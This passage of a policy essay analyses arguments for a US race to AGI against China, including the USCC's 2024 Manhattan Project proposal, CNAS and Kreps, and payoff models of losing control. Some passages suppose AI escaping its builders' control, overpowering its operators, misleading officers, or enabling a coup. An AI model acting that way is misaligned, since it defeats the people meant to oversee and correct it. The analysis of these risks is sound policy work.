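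Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends heavily on having many of the most important weapons, and robotics has advanced too slowly to mass-produce them soon.

Aschenbrenner's answer to this problem is robot factories, but people would have to build the first ones. He allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to far outgrow its rivals' and concedes that unknown frictions could slow this. A rival would have years to notice and respond. Software is the main exception, because a hacking tool needs no production line. Models such as Mythos are already good at finding software flaws, so this part of his case now looks stronger than the part about mouse-sized drones.

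Delay can hurt the defender too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that countries generally take a very long time to modify the systems their strategic defence depends on. If AI speeds up science enough, an adversary might find new ways to defeat those systems faster than the defender can fix them. The paper also suggests that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, but would risk a destabilising arms race.

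The dispute depends partly on whether the attacker or the defender faces longer delays. The attacker has to invent a new way to find or stop nuclear weapons, build it in quantity and rely on it without a realistic test. The defender can start with decoys, stricter isolation of its networks and new hiding places, none of which requires a scientific breakthrough. This probably favours the defender, except against a software attack that works the first time.

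### Theft and other limits on a lead

Even if AGI brought military superiority, the first country to build it might not stay ahead for long. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or even the weights of a finished AGI. He warned that China could then use a stolen model that could do AI research to start its own intelligence explosion. He wanted the laboratories locked down immediately.

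Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can secure models against theft quickly. They cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months of fixes are very unlikely to get them to four or five. A thief would still need engineers who can use and improve the model. Brundage adds that other states will not be far behind the United States by default, and that they will be limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running AI. Theft might therefore shrink an American lead without eliminating it, which gives hawks another reason to guard chips.

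The required lead may also be larger than racers expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through a series of capability levels. They think a country's advantage may depend on how many levels ahead it is, so that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The race frame suggests instead that a country that reaches a certain level would defeat any rival even one level behind.

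A gap that size would be hard to open if each improvement at the frontier cost more than the last and followers could use distillation to learn from the leader's models. It would be easier if AI kept finding more efficient ways to train its successors. Nobody knows which effect will be stronger.

The current lead looks thin by Aschenbrenner's standard. He calls two years a healthy lead and says that two months would leave no margin for safety. In cybersecurity, Moolenaar and Garbarino no longer count on a lead of even six months. Cybersecurity is only one field, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be useful for hacking first.

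A rival could also attack the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state that feared permanent subjection to consider sabotaging or bombing them, and Aschenbrenner predicts in a footnote that there will be a big incentive to disable enemy computing clusters before their owner gets too far ahead. This is a problem for anyone who wants to race, because if Beijing came to believe that AGI was a decisive weapon, it would have more reason to stop the United States from finishing one.

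### Kreps's case for moving faster

Kreps also favours speed, but her aim is to shorten the period before AGI arrives, not to help one side win. In her chapter for Perry World House and RAND, she argues that this period is the most dangerous because governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles, since progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters.

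AGI might then help keep the peace. A government considering sanctions or a blockade could use it to model how an opponent would interpret the move and whether fighting would spread. If rival governments used similar methods and assumptions, they might misread each other less often. Kreps imagines each government using its own system, with common protocols for testing and reporting.

Kreps assumes a fair amount of openness, with governments able to see how well rival models perform and how much computing power went into them. Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to become much more secretive, at least about their algorithms and weights, so a hawk cannot simply combine her case for speed with his. Kreps also admits that a state that discloses its progress could lose out to one that hides it, and names China as a country that might prefer secrecy. If AGI is 15 to 30 years away, as she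 assumes, the dangerous period could be long even if everyone hurried.

Brundage argues the opposite in the next chapter, warning that fast competition tempts developers to cut corners. Even if Kreps is right that speed would calm relations between governments, it does not follow that the United States must come first. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon.

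### How CNAS thinks states could gain or lose power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. It argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a reasonable cost compared with the alternatives, and sometimes it might not succeed at all.

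The think tank identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Aschenbrenner's argument depends mainly on economic growth and military capabilities. CNAS lists loss of control alongside these factors, which allows for the possibility that a country builds AGI first and ends up weaker. Describing AGI development as a race leaves out this possibility, because a country can lose a race only by finishing behind another.

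CNAS also divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the brink of it, only one has it, and both have it. The argument for racing is mostly about the third phase, which might be short. The phases could also be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. In that case, Washington might not know when it had won, or might panic over a Chinese lead that did not exist.

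Some of CNAS's recommendations are hawkish, such as keeping American technology from helping Chinese AI and running an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. CNAS also recommends talks with Beijing and better tracking of frontier models. It finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda but is not yet the "North Star" of Chinese AI, so it does not think China is straightforwardly racing.

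None of its nine main recommendations directly calls for American developers to show that they could control an AGI. One is that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Any misalignment or hidden behaviour in a Chinese AGI could remain after it was stolen.

### Assuming that the builder will be in control

Writers on this subject have argued in detail about submarines, sensors and factories, but many say much less about whether AGI would obey the country that built it. Fearon works through RAND's list of five hard problems for national security but says he does not have "considered views" on one of them, AI systems that threaten global security on their own initiative. Kreps calls AGI a general-purpose engine of prediction and planning. She worries about false outputs, which she thinks militaries could handle with protocols like those for aircraft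 maintenance. Her argument does not cover AI with unintended goals of its own.

These gaps only slightly weaken the arguments Fearon and Kreps each make against treating AGI as a decisive weapon. Control is much more important for people who want to race, because the weapon is worth little to a government that cannot direct it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how easily the assumption slips in. The paper compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a first strike is worth attempting only if the prize is larger than

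V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success is justified for any prize above about 12. With a 10% chance, the prize has to exceed 910, so fear of retaliation holds the attacker back.

The paper finds no such restraint in the AGI race, because AGI would give the leader complete domination and leave the loser unable to retaliate. It puts the condition that the AGI is "aligned with the Leader" in brackets. The paper does consider global catastrophe, but it assumes that a state cannot make one less likely by waiting. If waiting did help, the danger of losing control would discourage a racer much as the threat of retaliation discourages a nuclear attacker.

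Aschenbrenner expects extreme safety risks during an intelligence explosion, and says the United States might have to pause for six months or divert much of its computing power to alignment research. But he thinks a healthy lead would give America time to do this, a claim that needs its own defence. When he describes the hacking, drones and robot factories, he assumes that America would control them. If it lost control of the AGI, Americans would be exposed to the same capabilities on which he bases his case for a decisive weapon.

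Unlike the volume's other contributors on speed and deterrence, Brundage says plainly that developers do not yet know how to reliably understand or control these systems. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, asks Amodei why he assumes the United States will still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that wins wars. An AGI that could outwit every Russian or Chinese countermeasure might well outwit its American operators too. A weaker one might be easier to control, but the countermeasures Fearon describes would then probably work against it.

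Some defence analysts have started to treat controlling AI as a military problem in its own right. In March, CNAS (2026) predicted that trust would replace capability as the main limit on military AI, partly because of misalignment. A commander who is unsure what a system will do may be unwilling to use it, however capable it is.

Adding doubt about control to the prisoner's dilemma weakens the case for racing, though less than one might expect. Suppose that losing control is as bad for the United States as Chinese domination, and so scores 0. If China holds back, racing is worth 4 multiplied by the chance that the United States keeps control. Holding back is worth 3, so racing is better only when that chance is above three-quarters. The exact figure means little because the scores only rank the outcomes, but a country with no rival close behind has reason to wait until it is more confident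 of keeping control.

If China is certain to race, doubt that AGI can be controlled is not by itself a reason for the United States to hold back. An AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would endanger Americans too, so holding back would not protect them from it. Racing would still look better unless losing control would be both worse than Chinese domination and more likely in a race between the two countries than in a Chinese effort alone.

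## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund a crash programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Most people who argue for racing to AGI speak only for themselves, but the USCC is an official body, and few official documents have treated AGI as a weapon so plainly. This section examines how the commissioners reached their recommendation and what they thought about controlling AGI.

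### The commission and its members

Congress created the commission in October 2000 to report every year on how economic ties with China affect American security. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its 12 members, who hold hearings, receive public and classified briefings, and rely on a professional staff for much of the research. They cannot spend money or make rules, so a recommendation has no effect until legislators take it up.

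The members in 2024 included Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist who studies China; Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official for Asia; and Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the armed forces. None of the 12 was an AI researcher. Michael Kuiken, a former Senate aide, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the AGI idea to the other members.

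USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contained 32 recommendations, and all 12 members voted for it. They also voted on which ten mattered most, according to Cleveland's *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024). The AGI programme was first on that list, though the commission did not say the ten were in ranked order.

The members voted on the whole report, so their unanimity is weak evidence that all 12 wanted a race to AGI. A commissioner who cared mainly about duty-free parcels or Chinese batteries could have approved it for those recommendations. In her own statement, Cleveland described the technology recommendations as dealing with export controls, technology imports, American investment abroad and coordination with partners, without mentioning AGI.

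### What the commissioners asked for

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a report chapter that also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation includes two specific measures.

Under the first, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally votes money a year at a time, but a company deciding whether to build a huge data centre wants a longer commitment. A multiyear contract would let it borrow and build knowing it had a buyer. Kuiken told Axios that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch, but that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies. He said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had worked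 that way too.

The second measure concerns who gets supplies first. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the Pentagon can give an order one of two ratings. If a supplier cannot fill all its orders on time, DO-rated orders go ahead of ordinary commercial ones, and DX-rated orders go ahead of everything else. The commission wanted the defence secretary to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". That could cover chips and servers, and perhaps the transformers that supply a data centre with power, in which case an electricity company might have to wait for its own. The rating only moves an order up the queue and does not bring top funding, as MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported it would. If most AI equipment had the top rating, it would also do little to determine which AI company a chipmaker should serve first.

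The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose. The US Army ran the original project, and the government owned the bombs. The commission did not say whether the government would own the AGI, license it or be its biggest customer, and it did not name a budget, a deadline or a lead agency. Tong and Martina reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission gave no specific investment strategies.

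If something went wrong, a government that owned the system could order its staff to shut it down, whereas a customer might be able to do little more than stop paying. Contracts could have partly made up for this by letting the government withhold payment until independent testers had confirmed that people could correct and stop the system. The commission proposed two ways to speed up supply but attached no such condition to either.

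### Two definitions in one sentence

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added in the same sentence that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first standard but not the second.

A model that did every kind of mental work about as well as a competent professional would be AGI by the first half of the sentence but not by the second. A model fails the second standard if even one mathematician can beat it at one kind of problem. The first standard is close to the usual meaning of AGI, while the second is closer to superintelligence.

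This matters because the programme would have priority access to the country's chips. Officials could declare success well before they had the system the military argument depends on, or keep that priority for years after AI had learned to do most jobs. The safeguards would also have to differ, since a system that outthinks every expert would probably be much harder to supervise than one that matches an ordinary professional.

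In early press reports, MeriTalk and The Washington Times (2024) both quoted the commission as writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. The report on the commission's website now uses "surpass". "Usurp" was presumably a slip, though it fits a danger the commissioners left out, that AGI might seize power from humans. The commission has kept the definition, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper on China's open AI models, cites it in a list of key concepts.

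### Where safety and control appear

The 2024 report mentions AGI only where the commission recommends acquiring it. The chapter's section on AI is more than 25 pages long and covers chips, cloud computing, models, data, the Chinese military and robots. It does not discuss what AGI would be used for or how anyone would control it.

The commissioners did write about safety elsewhere. One box describes AI safety talks with China, including a British summit in November 2023 and a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The commissioners called China's involvement "surface-level engagement" and complained that Beijing would not make commitments on military AI. They treated the talks mainly as a test of Chinese sincerity and did not say what risks the two governments should reduce.

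Another box compares open models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. It mentions the argument that closed models make it easier to protect safety and prevent abuse. But for competition with China, the commissioners saw "one key distinction": open models give Chinese companies access to American technology.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) came closest to discussing the problem of control when it wrote about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA has little data from real wars, so its AI might give commanders false assessments or bad recommendations. Officers may not be able to see how an algorithm reached its answer, and an enemy could poison the training data. Experts in both countries also fear that AI could lead to hastier decisions in a crisis. The USCC therefore understood that an army can field an AI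 system that misleads its own officers, but it did not apply this point to the system it wanted the United States to build.

The chapter also discusses the Communist Party's control over Chinese chatbots. Chinese companies must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 that it will refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party. The commissioners thought these requirements might hold Chinese AI back. They may be right, but controlling what a chatbot says is very different from being able to correct or stop a powerful system.

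The AGI recommendation includes no testing before release, no condition for pausing the programme, and no role for the US AI Safety Institute, which existed at the time. The commissioners were more careful elsewhere in their ten recommendations. They wanted the Consumer Product Safety Commission to be able to order recalls of hazardous goods when a Chinese seller does not respond. They also wanted a classified assessment, within 180 days, of whether American intelligence agencies could detect Chinese preparations for war. They did not request a similar assessment of China's progress towards AGI, or of whether Americans could control an AGI of their own.

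Misalignment was already a known idea in government by then. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, had set up a centre for AI security research in 2023. The centre's founding director, Edmon Begoli, told The Washington Times in April 2024 that he was less worried about a machine that wanted to kill people than about one so good at its job that "it can hurt us because it's misaligned". The original project set a precedent for this kind of caution when its physicists, before testing a bomb, calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

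Axios asked Kuiken directly whether he thought the danger of humans losing control of AGI was real. "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week," he replied, adding that there were definitely risks along the way that people would have to confront. He first addressed which government should have AGI, which is what hawks usually mean by control, and then accepted that there is a problem but left it for later. Schriver, asked about regulation, said that Washington's light-touch approach did not concern him at that point and that he would worry more if Americans were complacent while China surged ahead.

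### The hearing behind the chapter

The chapter draws on a hearing that the commission held on 1 February 2024. The transcript, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), records one panel each on the risks of Chinese information technology, the Chinese military's use of AI and quantum technology, and commercial applications, but none on AGI.

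Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing, came closest to making the case for it. He described AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could find a software flaw, locate tanks in a satellite image or anticipate an enemy's response. He also argued that because China has about four times as many people as the United States, it could have four times the economy and perhaps four times the military if its workers became as productive as Americans. Technological parity would therefore mean that the West was losing, and he wanted the United States to make dominance its "north star".

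If Helberg's arithmetic is right, the United States needs a large and lasting lead in productivity. It might get that lead from AGI, or by spreading ordinary AI through its economy faster than China does. The argument therefore doesn't show that a single crash programme is the best approach.

Jacob Stokes of CNAS, the main witness on military AI, gave more cautious advice. He said there was little public evidence that the PLA was using AI at scale. He listed reasons why China might fall short, including corruption, a lack of trained people and the party's need for tight control, but warned against complacency. He wanted the United States to stay at the cutting edge of military AI and called robust testing a key part of that. He also recommended talking to China about military AI risks and assessing how the two countries' capabilities compared. The AGI recommendation includes the goal of US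 leadership but none of these three measures.

Other witnesses addressed narrower subjects. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND discussed how China could use language models to manipulate social media. Ngor Luong's testimony, published as CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, covered Chinese AI investment, the main institutions behind it and how China governs AI.

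Kuiken, who says he proposed the AGI programme, is not on the transcript's list of commissioners, so he seems to have joined after the hearing. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays on superintelligence appeared in June, between the hearing and the report, and may have influenced the proposal, though Kuiken didn't mention them to Axios. The hearing's three panels were not designed to test the idea.

### Helberg's claim and the report's mistakes

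On the day of the release, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take this extremely seriously. The Washington Times reported Kuiken as saying that the United States would be "at a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if the Chinese government reached AGI first.

The report gives no evidence for Helberg's claim. It documents China's wish to lead the world in AI and its spending on chips, but does not connect either to a plan for AGI. Critics pointed this out on the day of publication. Some compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead that did not exist.

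Judging by his account to Axios, Kuiken was probably not relying on secret evidence, though the commission does put some material from its briefings in a classified annex. He said he had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them if it was further ahead than they thought.

Critics also found technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to OpenAI's "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, since ChatGPT launched on a model called GPT-3.5. They called OpenAI "a closed model", though it is a company, and wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. The chapter also credits Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent with 33, 28 and 22 groups of data centres outside China but gives the total as 81 instead of 83.

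The commission can get the name of a chatbot wrong and still be right that AGI would transform the balance of power. Many AI experts who would never make such mistakes think AGI could arrive soon. But the errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the chapter before the commission used it to call for a wartime effort, which is a reason to examine its reasoning more closely. The missing evidence about China is a much bigger fault than the wrong product name.

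### Whether China is racing to AGI

China is clearly competing in AI, and DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive have both named AGI as a goal. Neither fact shows that the Chinese government has a programme to reach AGI before the United States does, which is the threat a Manhattan Project would be meant to counter.

Much of the commission's own evidence points to a broader industrial policy that could help a secret AGI project but would make sense without one. In 2017 the Chinese government called for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with targets that included an AI industry worth a trillion yuan. The "AI+" initiative of 2024 aimed to bring AI into traditional industries. The commission quotes an estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led semiconductor investment over about ten years, but chips have many uses besides training frontier models. Beijing also planned to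 raise the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025 and to build data centres in its western provinces, where energy is cheap.

The limited evidence on military purchases looks similar. Researchers at CSET examined almost 2,000 PLA contracts from April to November 2020 and found 119 directly related to AI. Of these, 38% were for autonomous vehicles, 17% for intelligence and surveillance, and only 4% for command and control. The commission rightly warned that these figures were public, incomplete and older than ChatGPT. They suggest that the PLA was buying tools for particular jobs, but they cannot rule out later or secret work on AGI.

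The chapter also shows the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were at least two years behind. Two months earlier, industry insiders had told *The New York Times* that the gap was at least a year. Baidu's chief executive complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them, which suggests the country was not putting all its resources into one project. The commissioners did not discuss whether to treat the American lead as an advantage to defend, as a hawk might, or as time to be careful, as someone worried about control might.

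Two months after the report came out, DeepSeek released a model that showed China was closer to the United States in AI than many Americans had thought. Kuiken told Axios that the United States should act decisively because surprises like this were always possible. His argument has some merit, since governments hide their most important weapons programmes and a country that waits for proof may act too late.

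But Kuiken applied the reasoning to only one danger. If the United States should assume that China may be further ahead than it looks, it should also assume that AI may be harder to control than it looks. Developers, like intelligence agencies, may not see the problem until late. Caution about China is a reason to go faster, while caution about AI is a reason to test more and perhaps go slower. Kuiken would need a further argument for why the first should take priority, and his stated preference for democracy over the Chinese government is not one.

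Later evidence complicates the picture. In March 2026, the USCC's *Two Loops* described a Chinese strategy built on putting AI to use. Chinese manufacturers use AI in their factories, which produce data that foreign companies lack. Open models need less computing power to run well, so China can do this without the best chips. The paper warns that even if controls on training chips succeed, China may still build AI advantages rooted in its physical economy.

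If that is right, a Manhattan Project for AGI would be aimed at a contest that China was not mainly trying to win. Someone who sees AGI as a decisive weapon could answer that it would soon make China's lead in manufacturing irrelevant. The dispute then returns to whether AGI would be that powerful, which evidence about Beijing's intentions cannot settle.

China's position may also be changing. CNAS found that AGI was rising on Beijing's agenda by August 2026, and Moolenaar and Garbarino now doubt the American lead in cybersecurity. Helberg's claim was unsupported when he made it and probably overstated. It would be less surprising now, but a small gap between the two countries' models is still weak evidence that Beijing has decided to race.

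### Who gains from calling it a race

The programme would have given public money to the AI, cloud and data-centre companies whose work it was meant to speed up. Helberg's connection with Palantir is therefore worth mentioning whenever someone quotes him, because the company sells software to the armed forces and could gain from a military contest in AI. In the same month, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, told a Washington audience that the United States faced a "compute gap". The commission found in its own chapter that the United States leads China in computing power.

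This fits Rendall and colleagues' argument that much of the lobbying behind the race frame comes from the technology industry, but it does not fully explain the recommendation. Kuiken, who had worked in the Senate, says the proposal came from him, and 11 other commissioners with varied backgrounds went along with it. The companies had something to gain, but many of the commissioners already agreed with them about China and had spent years warning about it before AGI became a fashionable subject in Washington.

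Industry might not have welcomed the military secrecy and government direction of the original Manhattan Project. Kuiken's version, with contracts and few stated conditions, would suit companies much better. If the commissioners had asked for government ownership or the power to stop a release, corporate support would have been a better test of how far the companies believed their own warnings.

### What became of the proposal

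In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting their report to Congress and the new administration. Axios found broad bipartisan interest in outcompeting China, but legislators were busy with a budget bill. Ritchie Torres invoked the Manhattan Project at the House hearing that June but did not set out a programme like the commission's.

Two years after the recommendation, Congress had not created or funded the programme. This is weak evidence of what legislators thought of the idea, because most of the commission's recommendations compete with hundreds of other demands on their time. Some may have doubted that AGI was near. Others may have concluded that American companies, which were already spending heavily to build it, did not need a government programme to speed them up. Nothing suggests that Congress held back because it feared losing control of AGI.

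The commission itself moved on to other subjects. Its hearing topics for USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) included Chinese manufacturing, China's ties with Russia, Iran and North Korea, Southeast Asia and the Pacific, space, and energy. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal to combine the offices that handle export controls and sanctions into a single agency, which would help keep chips from China.

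AI was again a major subject for the commission in November 2026. By then Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI proposal to Axios, were its chair and vice chair. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from the silicon wafers used to make chips to the weights of finished models, and another on how China collects and uses data.

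According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission made 30 recommendations. It wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. Like the DX rating, this would put American buyers first, but by restricting exports rather than giving orders to factories.

The story does not mention AGI. Short news reports leave things out, but one about AI and chips would probably mention a renewed call for a Manhattan Project. The AI measures it describes concern particular products and supply chains. Someone who saw AI as an important but ordinary technology might approach the subject this way.

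The commission now wants to require independent security evaluations and time-limited permits, which the 2024 proposal did not include, before AI is used for certain purposes in critical infrastructure, national security or the handling of sensitive personal data. It also wants companies to disclose where their models come from. Radio Free Asia presents these measures as a response to the risks of Chinese open-weight models and mentions no similar checks on an American AGI.

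## Whether racing makes loss of control more likely

The commission's proposal for a race to AGI contained no safeguards against losing control of it. Several writers argue that the race itself does harm, because competition leaves less time to learn how to control AGI and because losing control of an AGI worth racing for would be terrible. A defender could say that the race does no harm and that Congress might add safeguards later.

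### The trap in the argument for racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman reason from the racers' own assumptions. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. For the advantage to be decisive, AI has to be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. It also has to improve very fast, since rivals could match or interrupt slower progress.

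If Beijing believes all this too, an American project threatens China's survival even before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman expect China to consider a cyberattack or a limited strike on American data centres and chip plants. They see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The United States might hide its project, but the data centres and electricity use would probably give it away. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, which implies a race so close that neither side could spare any time for safety.

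Theft creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can copy the American model, the lead shrinks, and if they can't, Beijing has more reason to use force.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. They think policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, a government might accept risks like those of the Cuban missile crisis. This account seems to describe real governments better than Katzke and Futerman's model does, but it adds little to the case for racing, because a government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction has no reason to race for it.

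Katzke and Futerman argue that if a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be both more harmful and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. A system that could overpower China's armed forces could overpower America's too. To beat every rival army and every rival AI, it would also have to improve extremely quickly, perhaps by automating AI research. Methods that controlled one version might then fail on a far more capable one, leaving little time to invent new ones. Competition adds to the risk by drawing people and money away from control research.

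Only part of that is an argument against racing in particular. If AI can improve itself very quickly, a lone and careful developer would face the same problem, which is a reason for nobody to build superintelligence yet. The risk from racing is the extra haste and neglect that a competitor provokes.

The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is domestic. Whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or a few security officials, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China, and could more easily stage a coup. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but for a superintelligence to do the same, it would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Katzke and Futerman doubt that people working quickly and in secret could settle what those principles should be. This danger should trouble hawks who want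 to beat China in order to protect democracy.

A hawk can reject Katzke and Futerman's trap argument by denying that superintelligence would be decisive, but that gives up the main reason for racing to it. The argument also does not apply to the many hawks who only want a general lead in AI. Katzke and Futerman say the United States can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence.

### How haste affects safety research

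Racers have a good reply on safety, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out before they criticise it. Alignment researchers need capable models to study, because results from weak models may not hold for strong ones. Capable models can also do some of the alignment research. Slowing AI would therefore slow alignment research too, and the world might reach AGI later but no better prepared.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, each new model spends half as long at the frontier before a better one replaces it. Researchers who would have had a year to study a model and use it for safety work would get six months. They would therefore have done less safety research by the time each level of capability arrives, even if that research requires capable models. A race also tempts companies to assign more of their people and AI systems to making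 the next model stronger.

The argument that racing makes loss of control more likely holds only if racing does not bring in enough extra safety researchers to make up for the lost time. It might, since a government programme could hire many researchers. But some experiments take months however many people work on them, and laws and international agreements take even longer.

They also argue that racing reduces the value of existing safety research. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as the most capable system it has built stays within the range it knows how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a developer is about to leave that range. Such a test helps only if the developer can then stop, so a company that cannot pause without falling too far behind gains little from learning that its next model is dangerous.

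Rendall and colleagues add that rivals in a race keep secrets from each other and the public, which makes it harder to work together on safety. They also describe a "unilateralist's curse," in which developers disagree about what is safe and the least cautious one decides for everyone.

The case that racing makes loss of control more likely is mostly theoretical. Nobody has compared a world that raced to AGI with one that did not, and the size of the effect is unknown. It is fairly clear that racing raises the risk, though, because almost every proposed safeguard takes time.

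### A worked example

How much a government should worry depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose control. A simple game with invented numbers can illustrate this.

In the prisoner's dilemma that represents the case for racing, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. But they keep the payoff for racing alone at 4, even though a country racing alone can also lose control.

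Let L be the chance that any race, one-sided or two-sided, ends in loss of control, in which case everyone gets 0. Racing alone is now worth 4(1 − L), and mutual racing is worth 1 − L.

| Chance of losing control (L) | Racing while the rival holds back | Holding back while the rival holds back | Racing while the rival races | Holding back while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 | 3 | 0.95 | 0 |
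| 25% | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |

As in the earlier version of this game, if one side holds back, the other does best to hold back too when L is above 25%. A hawk who puts L at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race even if China is certain to hold back, while a hawk who puts it at 40% would rather hold back if China does. The two could agree about China, military power and the value of winning and still want opposite policies.

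The second hawk is in what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to. The amount of trust required depends on L as well. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth (1 − L)(1 + 3p). Restraint is better when

p > (1 − L) / 3L

If L is 40%, a government needs to be more than 50% sure it can trust its rival. If L is 60%, it needs to be only about 22% sure, and if L is 5%, no amount of trust is enough.

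Katzke and Futerman think restraint requires little trust. They value mutual restraint at 10 and mutual racing at 1 for each side, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap the last two numbers, because as printed it would not describe a trust dilemma.) Restraint is then the better choice for any government that is more than about 11% sure its rival will also show restraint. This supports their claim that inspections would not have to be perfect, but only for someone who already accepts that mutual restraint is ten times as good as a mutual race.

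Their other example makes racing look more reasonable. The United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, even though that risks everyone's. It would stop if an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

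The two governments may also disagree about L. Suppose Washington puts it at 5% and Beijing at 40%. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would have preferred mutual restraint, but it then races too, because its payoff is 0.6 if it races and 0 if it holds back. One government with a low estimate of L is therefore enough to start a race, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

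The 25% threshold assumes that loss of control is no worse than losing to China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If loss of control scores −10, racing alone is worth 4 − 14L, and holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back once L is above about 7%. A hawk who puts the chance of losing control at 10% would then want to hold back if China did. Many disagreements about racing may be about how bad each outcome is, which no safety test can settle.

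None of this establishes the true value of L. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all. Her conclusion is compatible with the positions of both hawks in the example, and professionals' numerical estimates of such risks vary widely.

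### The argument that a lead buys safety

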